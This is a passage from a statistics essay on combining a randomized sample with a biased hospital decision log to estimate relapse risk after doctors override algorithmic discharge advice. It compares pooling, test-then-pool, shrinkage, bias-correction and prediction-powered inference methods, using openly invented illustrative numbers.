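| Log alone | 100% | 2 | 0.2 | 4.04 |
| Precision weighting | 98% | 1.97 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Best weight | 36% | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.4 |

Precision weighting does worse here than using the randomized sample alone. The best weight cuts the error by more than a third, but the hospital can't calculate that weight without knowing the bias. The difference between the two estimates is an unbiased estimate of the bias, but its standard error is 1.51 points. Oberst and colleagues point out that estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity when the two estimates are independent. They also explain that no combination can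 do better than the randomized sample alone at every possible bias.

Their own proposal is to replace $b^2$ with the squared difference between the estimates. The next table compares this with other methods, assuming normally distributed errors and holding both standard errors fixed.

| Mean squared error if the log's bias is | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized sample alone | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
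| Precision weighting | 0.04 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 96.6 |
| Best weight, bias known | 0.04 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Estimated weight | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.25 |

When the bias is 2 points, having to estimate the weight removes most of the possible gain. The method is still fairly safe, because its error is never much larger than the randomized sample's. In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, it was still better than the unbiased estimate at levels of bias where the four alternatives they tried were worse.

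### Test-then-pool

The last row of the table describes a common procedure. The analyst tests whether the two estimates differ significantly, pools them by precision weighting if they don't, and otherwise uses only the randomized sample. When the true bias is 2 points, the test fails to detect it 74% of the time, and the procedure has the same mean squared error as pooling without a test. Its mean squared error peaks at about 5.4 when the bias is near 3 points, because a bias of that size makes the pooled estimate much less accurate but is still hard to detect.

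The result can also depend on a single patient. With these standard errors, the test rejects pooling if the estimates differ by more than about 3 points. If 17 of the 250 patients relapse (6.8%), the analyst pools and reports about 4%. If 18 relapse, she doesn't pool and reports 7.2%. For a year's 800 overrides, that raises the estimate from 32 relapses to 58. The lower estimate implies that the overrides add relapses, while the higher one implies that they are just about worth their extra beds.

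Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, recommend a smoother rule called soft thresholding. If the estimates differ by less than a threshold, the analyst uses the pooled estimate. Otherwise, she moves the randomized estimate towards the log by the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 points, the eighteenth relapse would change the estimate only from 5.3% to 5.7%. In their main example, the unbiased estimator was 41% as efficient as the restricted one. Test-then-pool had a mean squared error up to 75% above that of the unbiased estimator, while soft thresholding, with the threshold they recommend for that case, was at most 39% above it. The hospital's log is far more precise relative to its randomized sample, so the possible gains and losses are both larger.

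Confidence intervals are a more serious problem. In the hospital example, an ordinary 95% interval reported after the test would contain the true rate only about 24% of the time. Published simulations show the same problem in less extreme form. In *Experiment-selector cross-validated targeted maximum likelihood estimator for hybrid RCT-external data studies* (2022), test-then-pool raised the chance of detecting a real effect to as much as 93%, from 64% with the best analysis of the trial alone. But when the outside data were biased, coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 76%. Adaptive weights have the same weakness. In the simulations in *Adaptive Combination of Randomized and Observational Data* (2021), coverage dropped to 65% in some cases with badly specified models. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of trials that borrow outside patients as controls, lists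 several refinements, such as requiring evidence that the two sources are similar before pooling them.

Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, prove that even when the bias is unknown, a point estimate can be almost as accurate as if the analyst knew whether pooling was safe, but a confidence interval in general cannot be almost as short. Unless the analyst already has good reason to think the bias is small, an interval that is valid whatever the bias can be shorter than the interval from the trial alone by at most a constant factor. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026), which combines several estimates of the same effect by empirical Bayes, restates this limit.

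The hospital can instead state a limit on the log's bias. If it believes the bias is at most $B$ points, it can report 4% plus or minus $B + 0.4$ points. The randomized sample alone gives an interval of plus or minus 2.9 points, so using the log gives a shorter one only if $B$ is below about 2.5. If the hospital assumes that overridden patients are at most 1.5 times as risky as similar discharged patients, $B$ is 2.

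### Shrinkage towards the log, group by group

The prospects are better if the hospital wants separate estimates for many groups of patients. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, move each group's randomized estimate $r_k$ towards the log's estimate $o_k$ for the same group. If every group matters equally, their simplest estimator is

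$$\hat\tau_k = r_k - \lambda(r_k - o_k), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sum_k (r_k - o_k)^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of $r_k$. The analyst shrinks heavily when noise in the randomized estimates could account for most of the disagreement, and lightly when it couldn't. The same technique can pull reviewers' results towards their average, but here each group has its own target.

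Suppose the 250 patients fall into five age groups of 50. From youngest to oldest, the randomized relapse rates are 0%, 4%, 6%, 6% and 14%, and the logged rates are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. Each randomized estimate has a variance of about 11.3, so $\lambda$ is 56.5/74, or 0.76. The estimate rises from 0% to 1.5% for the youngest group and falls from 14% to 7.9% for the oldest.

Rosenman and colleagues prove that, whatever the log's bias, this kind of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than the randomized estimates alone if

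$$4\max_k \sigma_k^2 \le \sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

This requires at least four groups, and more if some estimates are much noisier than others. The proof assumes that the estimates are roughly normal, which is doubtful with three or four relapses per group. It also guarantees nothing about any single group or about the overall average. In the example, shrinking lowers the average of the five estimates from the correct 6% to 4.5%, so adding up shrunken estimates is a poor way for a hospital to estimate $m$.

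The gains depend on how well the analyst has adjusted the log. Rosenman and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 people and logs of 10,000 with an unrecorded confounder. Shrinking the trial estimates towards those from the raw log reduced the error by only about 1% with six groups and 5% with 20. After they reweighted the log by estimated propensities, which removed much of the bias, the reductions were about 25% and 40%.

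They also suggest converting $\lambda$ into a sensitivity parameter by finding how much hidden confounding would justify that amount of shrinkage. For the five age groups, this gives a limit of about 1.4 on the ratio of relapse risks. If the hospital's doctors think their unrecorded knowledge could produce a larger ratio, the analyst is relying too heavily on the log.

### Learning a correction for the log

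*Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses the trial to learn how the log's bias varies from case to case. The paper estimates treatment effects, but the hospital can use a simpler version because it needs only the risk at home.

1. Fit a model $\hat\mu(x)$ of relapse risk to the discharged patients in the log.
2. For the patients whom the draw sent home, regress the model's errors on their features:
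$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in \text{draw}} \big(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i) - \theta^\top X_i\big)^2.$$
3. Use $\hat\mu(x) + \hat\theta^\top x$ as the corrected risk for patients whom doctors admitted.

The correction estimates $\delta(x)$, the difference in risk between admitted and discharged patients with the same logged features. Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected estimates approach the truth as both samples grow, provided that the bias is linear in the features and the log covers the kinds of patients in the trial. Linear bias is a weaker assumption than unconfoundedness.

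For the average over the overridden patients, the correction adds little to the randomized estimate, because an intercept in the regression replaces the log's average with the draw's. The correction is mainly useful for patients outside the draw. The hospital's draw covers only patients recommended for discharge, so it excludes the 1,500 high-score patients a year whom doctors admitted as recommended. Suppose the relapse rates in the draw are 1.5% at low scores and 8.7% at middle scores, while the log gives 1% and 5.8%. The log is therefore too low by 0.5 and 2.9 percentage points. Extending this bias in a straight line gives 5.3 points at high scores, which raises the estimated risk there from the log's 8% to 13.3%, or from 120 relapses among the 1,500 to about 200. If the bias is instead proportional to the risk, the same data give 12%, or 180 relapses. The straight-line estimate also has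 a standard error of nearly 5 points.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee STAR experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They created a biased log by removing the better-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and drew their small "trial" only from rural and inner-city schools. The corrected predictions were consistently more accurate than those from either source alone. But they introduced the bias by much the same rule in all kinds of school, so a correction learned in some schools was likely to work in the others. A correction may transfer less well between doctors' decisions, because doctors may use private information quite differently when the algorithm recommends admission than when it doesn't.

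### Methods that stay unbiased

The log can also improve the randomized estimate without putting it at risk. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model's average prediction for all cases, then correct it with the model's average error in the few cases whose outcomes they know:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

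For the hospital, $f$ is a relapse model trained on the log, $N$ is the number of overridden patients, and $n$ is the number sent home by the draw. The model predicts an average relapse rate of 4% for both groups. Sampling error aside, 6% of the drawn patients relapse, so the correction adds 2 points and the estimate is 6%. This is the doubly robust estimator again, and because the hospital set the propensities itself, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If some patients had a higher chance of being drawn than others, the analyst has to weight the model's errors to account for that.

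A good model makes the interval shorter, because its errors vary less than the outcomes do:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}.$$

If a hospital randomizes 400 patients out of 8,000 overrides and the relapse rate is 4%, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.98 percentage points without a model. A model that explains 30% of the variance in outcomes reduces the standard error to 0.83 points, which is what the hospital would get by randomizing about 560 patients without a model.

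However, explaining 30% of the variance is very difficult when relapses are rare. The model would have to identify, for example, a tenth of the patients with a 36% risk and leave the rest with a risk below 0.5%. The hospital's score groups explain about 1.4%, which would barely change the standard error. Explaining 30% is more realistic for common or continuous outcomes, such as length of stay.

A poor model can even reduce precision. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the outcomes, as it is for a model that ranks patients correctly but exaggerates the differences between them more than twofold. The remedy is to treat the predictions as a control variate, a quantity whose average the analyst knows well and can use to cancel noise:

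$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n - \lambda\big(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\big).$$

If the drawn patients have higher predicted risks on average than overridden patients in general, the analyst lowers their relapse rate to compensate. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best $\lambda$ is close to $\text{Cov}(Y,f)/\text{Var}(f)$, which is near zero for a useless model. *PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ from the data and proves that, in large samples, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one that ignores the model.

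Survey statisticians have long used similar estimators. In separate simulations, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that prediction-powered intervals achieved their stated coverage, while an earlier method that also corrects for prediction error did not. Chen and colleagues object to a related approach, which uses the log only to adjust a trial's results, because it leaves much of the log's information unused. The guarantee depends on that restriction. But the log's likely bias comes from information that doctors have and the log lacks, and the hospital set out to measure the value of that information. A method that accepts some of that bias to gain precision can remove the overrides' value from the estimate, so it is safer as a secondary analysis.

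### What must match between the samples

Prediction-powered inference requires that the small sample be drawn at random from the patients whose average is being estimated, and that the model be trained on separate data. The model can be years old or come from another hospital without biasing the estimate. Pooling and shrinkage require much stronger assumptions, because they treat the outcomes in the log as evidence about that same average.

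The most obvious way for the samples to differ is in case mix. If doctors exempted patients from the draw for reasons they didn't record, reweighting by logged features won't make the samples match. The samples can also differ in timing. A draw held only in winter might show a higher relapse rate than a log covering the whole year, and the analyst could mistake this seasonal difference for hidden confounding.

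A new version of the algorithm changes which decisions count as overrides. If the designers lower its cutoff so that it recommends admission for the riskier middle-score patients, the remaining restrictive overrides involve lower-risk patients than those in the four years of logs. The reviewers in the randomized sample also need to resemble those in the log, because doctors who volunteer for the draw may override more readily than their colleagues, and so admit less risky patients. *Discretion in the Loop* adds that reviewers may rely less on an algorithm if its rate of false alarms rises, which could make even a good trial out of date.

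Most of this literature, including the work from 2026, concerns medical trials or general statistical theory. No published study yet seems to combine a randomized sample with a decision log to value human overrides of algorithmic advice. The hospital calculations above are therefore the best available guide to how such a study might turn out, but they depend on invented numbers.

### Testing assumptions about the log

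An analyst can also use the randomized sample to test the sensitivity limits assumed for the log. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses a trial to test whether hidden confounding exceeds a given strength, then turns the test into a lower bound on that strength.

Suppose the analyst assumed that overridden patients are at most 1.2 times as risky as similar discharged patients, which, given the log, implies a relapse rate of at most 4.8%. If 23 of the 250 drawn patients relapse (9.2%), the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 6%. That rules out any limit on the risk ratio below about 1.5, including the analyst's 1.2. If only 15 relapse (6%), the data are consistent even with no hidden confounding, although this example has some.

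The test can therefore show that a limit is too low, but not that it is high enough. Doctors might admit unusually risky patients in one group and unusually safe ones in another, so the errors cancel in the average. Testing each group separately could reveal this, but with 50 patients in a group, it would detect only a very large difference.
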